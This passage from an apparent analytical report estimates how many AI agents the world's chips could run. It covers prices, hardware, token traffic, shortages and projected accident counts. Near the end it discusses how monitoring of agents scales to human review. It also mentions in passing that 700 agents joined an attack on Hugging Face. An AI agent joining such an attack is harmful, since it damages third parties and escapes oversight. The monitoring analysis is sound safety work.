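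The studies' estimates differ mostly because they cover different buyers. Suppose a model that scores 80 costs $10 in January, and a new model with the same score costs $1 in December. The lowest price for a score of 80 has fallen tenfold, but many customers will stay with the model they have, or pay $10 for a new one that scores 95. Emberson and Roodman's figure describes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index covers models at every level of quality.

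The rate of decline also depends on the performance level chosen. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across levels. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at first and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. The average of 13-fold a year therefore depends on how many newly achieved levels the sample includes.

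Zhu's estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 29% to 59% a year depending on how the calculation handles measurement error and which benchmarks link older models to newer ones. Some of those benchmarks may have leaked into the models' training data. Half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models appeared, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

The per-task result is limited evidence because the token counts all come from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu concludes that the series can't be used to test the 13-fold figure, so its failure to establish a fall in prices per task isn't evidence that they stayed level.

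Even a perfect price series would not measure the ceiling, because a price combines several things:

**price per task = agent-hours per task × cost of a GPU-hour ÷ (agents per GPU × (1 − seller's margin))**

Only the number of agents per GPU moves the ceiling. A price could fall 13-fold partly because the seller cut its margin from 80% to 60% (a factor of 2), the same computing power cost a third less (1.5), and the agent finished in half the time (2). Together these changes account for a factor of 6, so the number of agents per GPU would have risen only about 2.2-fold.

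There is some evidence for two of these factors. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but didn't test, that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge a premium until competitors catch up, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* and Pplware. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI finding that chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI also puts the GB300 at 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also works out to about 49% a year over nine years.

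Dividing the price declines by 1.49 removes the gain from cheaper hardware and leaves an annual fall of 8.7-fold in Emberson and Roodman's data, 3.4- to 6.7-fold in Gundlach and colleagues', and only 1.1-fold in Zhu's per-token index. These figures still include changes in margins, and the first two also include any saving from shorter tasks.

### Larger models and longer sessions

Growing model size is one of several trends that lower the ceiling, and it matters most on older hardware. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and its successor K3 has 2.8 trillion, which would take up 1.4 TB in 4-bit form. A GB300 rack can hold K3 and still use 93% of its memory for caches, but an eight-GPU H200 server can't hold it and has to split it with a second server. Nvidia's figures fit this explanation. They put the GB300's advantage over the H200 per megawatt at up to 15-fold with the 1.6-trillion-parameter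 DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80-fold with K3.

Larger models also reduce the number of fast agents that new hardware can serve. At 180 tokens a second and 100,000 tokens of context, the example rack could serve 7.5 agents per GPU. With 1.4 TB of weights to read instead of 0.5 TB, this falls to 5.

Longer contexts usually reduce capacity more than larger models do. In Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, total output drops twelvefold when the input per request grows about fivefold, from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens. This estimate overstates the loss for agents because it treats every request as new, and the computation needed to read an input grows faster than the input's length. An agent that keeps its cache between steps avoids most of this work, so capacity for such agents should fall closer to fivefold.

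More reasoning per step reduces the number of steps an agent completes per hour far more than it lowers the ceiling on agent-hours. Suppose an agent writes 28 tokens a second and its tools take about 4 seconds per step. If its replies grow from 444 tokens to 2,000, it spends 95% of its time writing instead of 80%. Where bandwidth is the limit, the chips can then serve about 15% fewer agents, and each agent completes 48 steps an hour instead of about 180.

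Extra reasoning also fills up the context. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents on Kimi K3 at different levels of thinking effort. For every token they wrote, the agents read 25 cached tokens at low effort and 38 at maximum effort. More effort can still reduce total work by avoiding failed attempts. On one task with a vague description, agents succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort, so a low-effort agent would need about two attempts on average. Four of the five tasks were easy enough that extra effort made little difference to the success rate.

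Some agents make several model calls at once, for example to try four solutions in parallel. The memory they need depends heavily on how much context the calls share. If each of four calls needs its own 100,000-token cache, the agent uses four times as much memory as it would for one call. If the calls have their first 90,000 tokens in common and the server stores that part once, the total is 130,000 tokens, or 1.3 times as much as for one call.

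### How fast tokens per task are growing

Few studies measure change over time, and most compare kinds of work at one date. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), for example, found that coding agents cost far more than coding chats because they repeatedly feed the same growing context into the model. Epoch AI's figures suggest the size of the difference for a single request. The average request on OpenRouter had about 6,000 input tokens, while requests from coding agents averaged about 25,000. An agent also makes dozens of requests per task.

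OpenRouter's data show a shift toward heavier work over time. Programming rose from 11% of queries to about 50% during 2025, according to IT-Online. Average tokens per request can therefore grow quickly across the industry even if no individual task comes to need more tokens.

The research firm Gartner expects the inference cost of an agent-based process to rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite efficiency gains, according to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. That is about 2.2-fold a year from 2026. The forecast covers cost per process, so some of the increase could come from agents running longer, which would not lower the ceiling on agent-hours.

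### Two projections from one starting point

These trends have opposite effects depending on which agents are counted. The next table starts from 75 million agents, roughly the geometric middle of Li's range for frontier models in October 2026. It assumes that the hardware is the stock of chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 and that its capacity grows 2.5-fold during 2028. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has recently grown at that annual rate.

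In one projection, agents stay as capable as the best agents of 2026, and the compute each one needs falls by two-thirds every year, a rate well within the range of the price studies. In the other, agents always use the newest model, and the compute each one needs doubles every year even after efficiency gains. That growth is slightly slower than Gartner's forecast implies.

| | October 2026 needs | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
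|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware capacity | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Compute per agent, 2026 capability | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| **Agents of 2026 capability** | **75 million** | **300 million** | **2.2 billion** |
| Compute per agent, newest model | 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| **Agents on the newest model** | **75 million** | **32 million** | **39 million** |

By the end of 2028 the two numbers differ by a factor of 56, although the hardware is the same. They are alternatives, so adding them would count the chips twice. If half the chips ran each kind of agent, there would be about 1.1 billion older-style agents and 20 million on the newest model.

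Neither growth rate is well established. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by only 10% a year, close to what Zhu's per-token index suggests, there would be about 240 million agents of 2026 capability at the end of 2028 instead of 2.2 billion. Long contexts are a reason to expect gains below threefold, because gains there depend on smaller caches. If hardware capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of agents running the newest model rises only if the compute each one needs grows more slowly than that. If the compute per agent tripled every year, the ceiling would fall to about 16 million by the end of 2028.

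### Cheaper agents and the rebound effect

When a service becomes more efficient, its price usually falls and people use more of it. This rebound effect can cancel the savings entirely. Epoch AI expects something similar for AI, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile.

The rebound changes how much of the ceiling customers use but doesn't move the ceiling. Suppose a data center has room for 100 agents and customers run 60. A software update raises the limit to 200, and the operator halves the price. The data center goes from 60% to 75% full if customers respond by running 150 agents, but drops to 45% if they run only 90.

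Over several years, strong demand can raise the ceiling indirectly. A data center that stays nearly full at lower prices may earn enough to justify buying more chips, but those chips still need memory from the same factories and electricity to run. Until the new chips arrive, extra demand can only fill idle capacity, displace other work or push prices back up.

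## Actual agent use compared with the ceiling

By spring 2026 the world's AI traffic was equivalent to at most a few million busy coding agents, far below Li's ceiling of 33 to 171 million frontier agents for the chips shipped through 2027. Yet AI companies were already rationing access to their models. Their customers could use only the chips running at the time, minus the capacity taken up by training and other work.

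### From token traffic to agents

OpenAI's API for other companies' software handled 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026, Hindustan Times reports. The March figure is 900 billion tokens an hour. Converting it into agents takes one division:

**concurrent agents = tokens per hour ÷ tokens per agent-hour**

The divisor, tokens per agent-hour, is hard to estimate, but Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, has published figures that help. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, his team's roughly 100 instances of the coding agent Codex used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. If all 100 ran nonstop, they worked 72,000 agent-hours and used about 8.4 million tokens per agent-hour. If they ran half the time, they used twice as many tokens per agent-hour.

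The next table divides OpenAI's March traffic by each of four values. The request size of 27,000 tokens is the mean input in AA-AgentPerf, and 88,000 tokens is the median in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions.

| Assumed agent | Tokens per agent-hour | Concurrent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 30 tokens a second, input not counted | 108,000 | 8.3 million |
| 180 requests an hour with 27,000 tokens of input | 4.9 million | 180,000 |
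| Steinberger's Codex agents | 8.4 million | 110,000 |
| 180 requests an hour with 88,000 tokens of input | 15.9 million | 57,000 |

The 8.3 million figure is almost certainly wrong, because traffic totals normally include input, and an agent reads far more than it writes. The other three rows differ by a factor of three. They are all based on the assumption that agents generated all the traffic, so the true number of busy coding agents was lower. But an agent that spends most of its time waiting might make only ten requests an hour. At 27,000 tokens per request, the same traffic could come from 3.3 million such agents.

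Steinberger's bill can also be used to check the price of an agent-hour. The bill, which OpenAI paid, was $1.3 million at list prices, or about $18 per agent-hour. Most of that was a surcharge for faster replies, and Steinberger estimated the cost without it at around $300,000, or $4 per agent-hour. The worked example for Claude Fable 5 came to $25.50 per agent-hour. At an 80% margin and $4 per GPU-hour, a price of $4 per agent-hour implies about five agents per GPU, near the top of Li's frontier range. The estimate of agents per GPU would be lower if the agents were often idle.

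### Other measures of use

The next table converts other token flows to agent-hours at Steinberger's figure of 8.4 million tokens per agent-hour. Anthropic's row needs no conversion because Anthropic counted its own agents directly.

| Source | Reported use | Concurrent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's employees | 60 trillion tokens in a month | 10,000 |
| Anthropic's main internal platform, August 2026 | Direct count | 30,000 |
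| OpenRouter's agent traffic, August 2026 | 7.3 trillion tokens, probably per day | 36,000 |
| OpenAI's API, March 2026 | 15 billion tokens a minute | 110,000 |
| All providers | 40 quadrillion tokens in a quarter | 2.2 million |

The total for all providers is an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View, which Epoch AI cited in May 2026. It includes tokens from chatbots and Google's search summaries, so 2.2 million is too high a figure for busy coding agents if the token total is right. The result would be 3.7 million at the table's lower rate of token use and 1.1 million at the higher rate.

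OpenRouter sorts its customers' accounts into agents, people and a mixed group, using signals such as how often they call tools and how long they pause between requests. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents' tokens grew 14-fold in the six months to August, while people's grew 2.8-fold. The chart shows a seven-day average, which suggests that 7.3 trillion is a daily figure; a weekly total of that size would correspond to only about 5,000 agents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, attributes nearly all of the relative growth to cached tokens. The chips' arithmetic load therefore grew much less than 14-fold, although the caches still needed memory.

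Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic's 30,000 agents did research and engineering work for the company itself. At one to five frontier agents per GB300, they would need 6,000 to 30,000 of these chips, or about 15,000 to 75,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic was using 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and surely had more by August. Even a company that builds agents and uses them heavily was using only a few percent of its compute for these agents.

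### Rationing in spring 2026

In March, when Anthropic limited use at peak hours, one programmer reported using up his allowance in about 45 minutes, after weeks of never reaching it. Anthropic's outages also drove away some business customers. The head of the software company Retool considered Anthropic's model the best for his product but switched to OpenAI's because of the outages. On April 20 GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing code, stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding agent, according to Hindustan Times.

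None of this proves a shortage of chips. Outages can come from faulty software, and a company that charges a flat monthly fee has reason to limit heavy users even when it has chips to spare. That reason is strong in Steinberger's case, where a $200 Codex subscription buys usage worth $5,000 to $6,000 at list prices.

Rental prices are better evidence, because companies that rent out chips have no flat fees to protect. An hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $2.75 in February and $4.08 in April, according to the data company Ornn. The cloud company CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and begun asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. It could make such demands only because customers had few alternatives, though it would have had less need to lock them in if it expected the shortage to last.

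### Is demand outgrowing supply?

In its May article, Epoch AI put the capacity of the world's Blackwell chips at 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on input length, and expected it to grow 3.4-fold a year. Google's token traffic and Exponential View's world total were both growing about tenfold a year.

The level of demand is less certain than its growth. Epoch estimated what would happen if all the world's software engineers who use AI daily, about 47% of 30 million, used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple:

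- Meta's average was about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.
- Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6.

Together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. At the longest contexts, the lower figure would use 40% of the Blackwells' capacity, and the higher one would require eight times their full capacity. The Apple figure is a spending limit rather than average use, so the top of the range is probably much too high.

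Actual traffic looks small compared with the ceiling. Exponential View's total works out to 5 billion tokens a second. If it includes input, as Google's total very likely does, only a small part is output. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, customers would have received about 560 million output tokens a second, or 3% of what the Blackwells could produce. With 128,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they would have received about 39 million, or 8% of what the Blackwells could produce with that much input.

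Chips could still be scarce for two reasons. Epoch's guesses about profit margins imply that GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much per output token to serve as Kimi K2.6, the model behind the capacity estimate. Customers also get only about a quarter of the chips' time in the middle case of the earlier calculation of the available ceiling (40% of chips, in use 60% of the time). If all the traffic had gone to models as expensive as GPT-5.5, it would have taken up about 45% to 125% of the available capacity. The true share was lower on average because much of the traffic went to smaller models and older chips served some of it. The share could still have been close to 100% for frontier models during busy hours.

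Epoch warns that the token totals don't distinguish large models from small ones, so tenfold growth in tokens may not require ten times as many chips. If customers had moved to smaller models and the average token took a third as much computing as a year earlier, that growth would require only 3.3 times as much computing, about the same as the growth in supply. Longer contexts, however, increase the computing needed per token. The rationing and the rents suggest that demand for computing outran supply that spring, but probably by much less than the token totals imply.

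### Autumn 2026

Chip rents kept rising, with an H100 going from just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 to nearly $3 in August, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. In October a16z published Ornn's data for the year so far. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, while iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54%, respectively.

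Both reports show increases, though of different sizes. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more than in January. Chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so a rise across old and new models is hard to explain without a shortage. According to iXBT, rents for the H100 and B200 had fallen about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering, so part of the Blackwell increase between February and April was a rebound.

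The evidence from AI companies' own products is weaker. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, interpreted the prices OpenAI introduced in September as a sign that compute was scarce. In November, OpenAI's subscribers began reaching their usage limits up to 40% faster with the new GPT-6.2 models, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* reports that the company was correcting a billing error. The limits still mattered mainly to heavy Codex users.

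Token prices fell while rents rose. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to $0.99 in early September. A chip can earn more per hour while tokens get cheaper if it handles more of them. Cached input makes this possible, and its share of traffic was growing. Customers may also have moved to cheaper models, so the falling index doesn't show that frontier agents had become easier to get.

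Supply had also grown faster than the 3.4-fold Epoch expected in May. Li later found that agent capacity had grown 4.6-fold, though this was still less than half the growth in token traffic.

### Why a shortage fits with a high ceiling for 2027

At one to five frontier agents per GPU, the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could run 3.4 to 18 million frontier agents if they did nothing else. The middle case for the available ceiling assumes 20% of that capacity, which could run 0.7 to 3.5 million. The world's token traffic in early 2026 was equivalent to 1.1 to 3.7 million busy coding agents. The last two ranges overlap almost completely, so a shortage of frontier models at busy times is roughly what these estimates would lead us to expect.

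The comparison is rough because it leaves out older chips, treats the GB200 as equal to the GB300, and counts all traffic as coming from frontier agents. But it shows that actual use was already close enough to the available ceiling for that limit to matter, though not to the hardware ceiling for 2027.

The 33 million GB300-equivalents behind Li's estimate are about ten times the Blackwell stock of late 2025. If demand for computing grew tenfold a year for two years, it would rise 100-fold, and the shortage at the end of 2027 would be much worse than in 2026. If demand grew threefold a year, it would rise ninefold, and the new chips would roughly keep up.

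### The case for a glut

Supply lags demand because companies that order chips, memory and buildings during a shortage receive them a year or more later, whatever has happened to demand in the meantime. Suppose demand and available capacity are both 100 at the end of 2026, and capacity grows 3.4-fold in 2027 from orders already placed. If demand grows tenfold, customers want 1,000 units of computing and get 340. If demand grows 2.5-fold, which is still very fast by ordinary standards, customers want 250 units and about a quarter of the capacity stands idle.

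Several things could slow growth in agent use, including customers' budgets. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging employees to use more tokens, then capped their spending. Accenture told its staff to stop using AI for basic tasks such as turning PDFs into slides. OpenAI's researchers, who don't face such limits, each use about $600 worth of tokens a day. At the $25.50 an hour calculated for Fable 5, that pays for about one agent running around the clock. Few employers could afford that for every office worker.

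Some current demand also depends on subsidies. Customers who get $5,000 of usage for $200 would presumably use less at full price. The revenue check on Li's estimate also suggests that demand at full price is limited, since selling 20% of the 2027 capacity at list prices would bring in several times the revenue that the leading developers are on course to earn.

Investors have begun to worry too. Asianet Newsable reports that AI stocks fell sharply for two weeks in October 2026, with the heaviest losses among companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out. Hardware makers have been cautious for longer. Their fear of idle factories is one reason supply has grown too slowly, and it makes a glut less likely. Bank of America's analysts expected demand for CoreWeave's services to exceed supply through at least 2029.

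Long leases give a little evidence of what the market expects. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a provider in eastern China offered H100s for five years at 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour, 3.4% less than a one-year quote in the northwest. A provider who expected the shortage to worsen would ask for more on a long lease. But a customer who expected a glut would be unlikely to pay almost full price until 2031 for a chip that dates from 2022. The contract was still under negotiation, and two quotes from different regions are weak evidence.

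A shortage through 2027 looks somewhat more likely than a glut, given how widely rents were still rising in October.

### How many actions an agent takes in an hour

Forecasting accidents requires knowing how many actions agents take as well as how many hours they work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. The platform's 30,000 agents worked about 22 million agent-hours that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each agent averaged at least 45 decisions an hour.

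Steinberger's agents made about 105 requests an hour. A request isn't quite the same as an action, because the model may call several tools in one reply or none. His agents also ran in the faster mode, which shortens each step.

Data on interactive coding sessions show the number of actions per session but not per hour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, each followed by around ten actions such as reading a file or running a command, for a total of about 40 actions. That is close to the 38 requests per session in Artificial Analysis' sample. Each instruction led to about five actions for novices and about twelve for experts, so the same software acts more independently when experts use it.

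If those 40 actions took half an hour, the rate would be 80 an hour, but it would be much lower if the session stayed open all day while its user did something else. The analysis leaves out agents that run without a user present, which probably act more steadily.

A round figure of 60 actions an hour lies between the two hourly rates. It is well below the 180 steps in the earlier worked example, where no tool ran for long.

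### From the ceiling to accidents

An agent running nonstop at 60 actions an hour takes 525,600 actions a year. The next table multiplies this by various numbers of agents, then by an invented rate of one serious accident per 10 billion actions.

| Agents running all year | Actions per year | Serious accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million (world traffic, early 2026) | 1.2 × 10^12 | 120 |
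| 33 million (low end of the frontier range) | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1,700 |
| 171 million (high end of the frontier range) | 9.0 × 10^13 | 9,000 |
| 1.9 billion (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 1.0 × 10^15 | 100,000 |

With 45 actions an hour instead of 60, the frontier range would produce 1,300 to 6,700 accidents. If agents got only 20% of the chips, the number at 60 actions an hour would be 350 to 1,800.

The action rate and the number of agents per chip have to come from agents running at the same speed, so it would be a mistake to multiply these numbers of agents by Steinberger's 105 actions an hour. Steinberger's agents are faster, and where bandwidth is the limit, fewer of them would fit on each chip and the total number of actions would change little.

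Other forecasts can also be checked against the ceiling. IDC expects agents to carry out 217 billion actions a day by 2029, or 7.9 × 10^13 a year. At 60 actions an hour, that would require 150 million agents running around the clock. The chips shipped through 2027 could support that many frontier agents only if nearly all the chips ran one of the frontier models that need less compute. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 8% of the chips would be enough. IDC's forecast is physically possible, but unless hardware capacity grows a great deal after 2027, most of those actions will have to come from models that use less compute.

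The same scaling applies to supervision. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which reviews agents' work afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 to people. If 33 million agents were supervised this way, people would have to read about 55,000 transcripts a week, and the number would rise to about 285,000 for 171 million agents. Anthropic may have set its threshold for human review to suit the number of people available, so a larger operator could send people a smaller share of transcripts and accept the added risk.

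### Limits of the accident calculation

The ceiling limits how often agents can cause harm, but not how much harm one accident does. If 1,700 accidents cost $10,000 each, the total is $17 million, far less than the cost of a single billion-dollar accident. Most agent actions are probably harmless, like opening a file. An agent with access to a power station or a bank's payment system can do far more damage in one action, and such agents may be a tiny share of the total.

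Accidents also may not happen independently, because thousands of agents can run the same model and share its flaws, as the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face showed. If 1,700 independent accidents were expected per year, the actual number would fall between about 1,600 and 1,800 in 95% of years. If accidents instead came in groups of 1,000, each caused by one flaw shared by many copies, the average would still be 1,700. But about 18% of years would have no accidents and 24% would have 3,000 or more, so a first year with few accidents would be little help in predicting the second.

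Including cheap models changes the result more than anything in the frontier estimate. If half the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and the other half ran the most demanding frontier model, there would be 950 million DeepSeek agents and 16.5 million frontier agents. At equal accident rates per agent, the DeepSeek agents would cause 98% of the accidents. Their accident rate could be higher because they make more mistakes, or lower because people give them less dangerous work. A limit on accidents across the economy depends more on the 1.9 billion agents possible if all the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro than on the 33 to 171 million possible with frontier models.

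The error rate is the least certain number. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions. Treating every blocked action as an accident would raise the estimate for 33 million agents from 1,700 accidents a year to 370 million. That would be far too high, because some of the blocked actions were surely harmless and the monitor prevented the rest. But the monitor may have missed some harmful actions, so the figure isn't a strict upper limit.

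Even a perfect safety record would leave a wide range of possible accident rates. When something never happens in N independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/N, at 95% confidence. If none of the billion actions on Anthropic's platform in August had caused a serious accident, the rate could still be as high as three per billion. That is 30 times the invented rate, and 33 million agents could then cause 52,000 accidents a year. The frontier ceiling, by comparison, is uncertain by a factor of five.

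Showing that the accident rate is no higher than one in 10 billion actions would require 30 billion actions without an accident. At August's pace, agents on Anthropic's platform would need two and a half years to perform that many, and the company would replace the model several times before then. A fleet of 33 million agents would perform them in about 15 hours.
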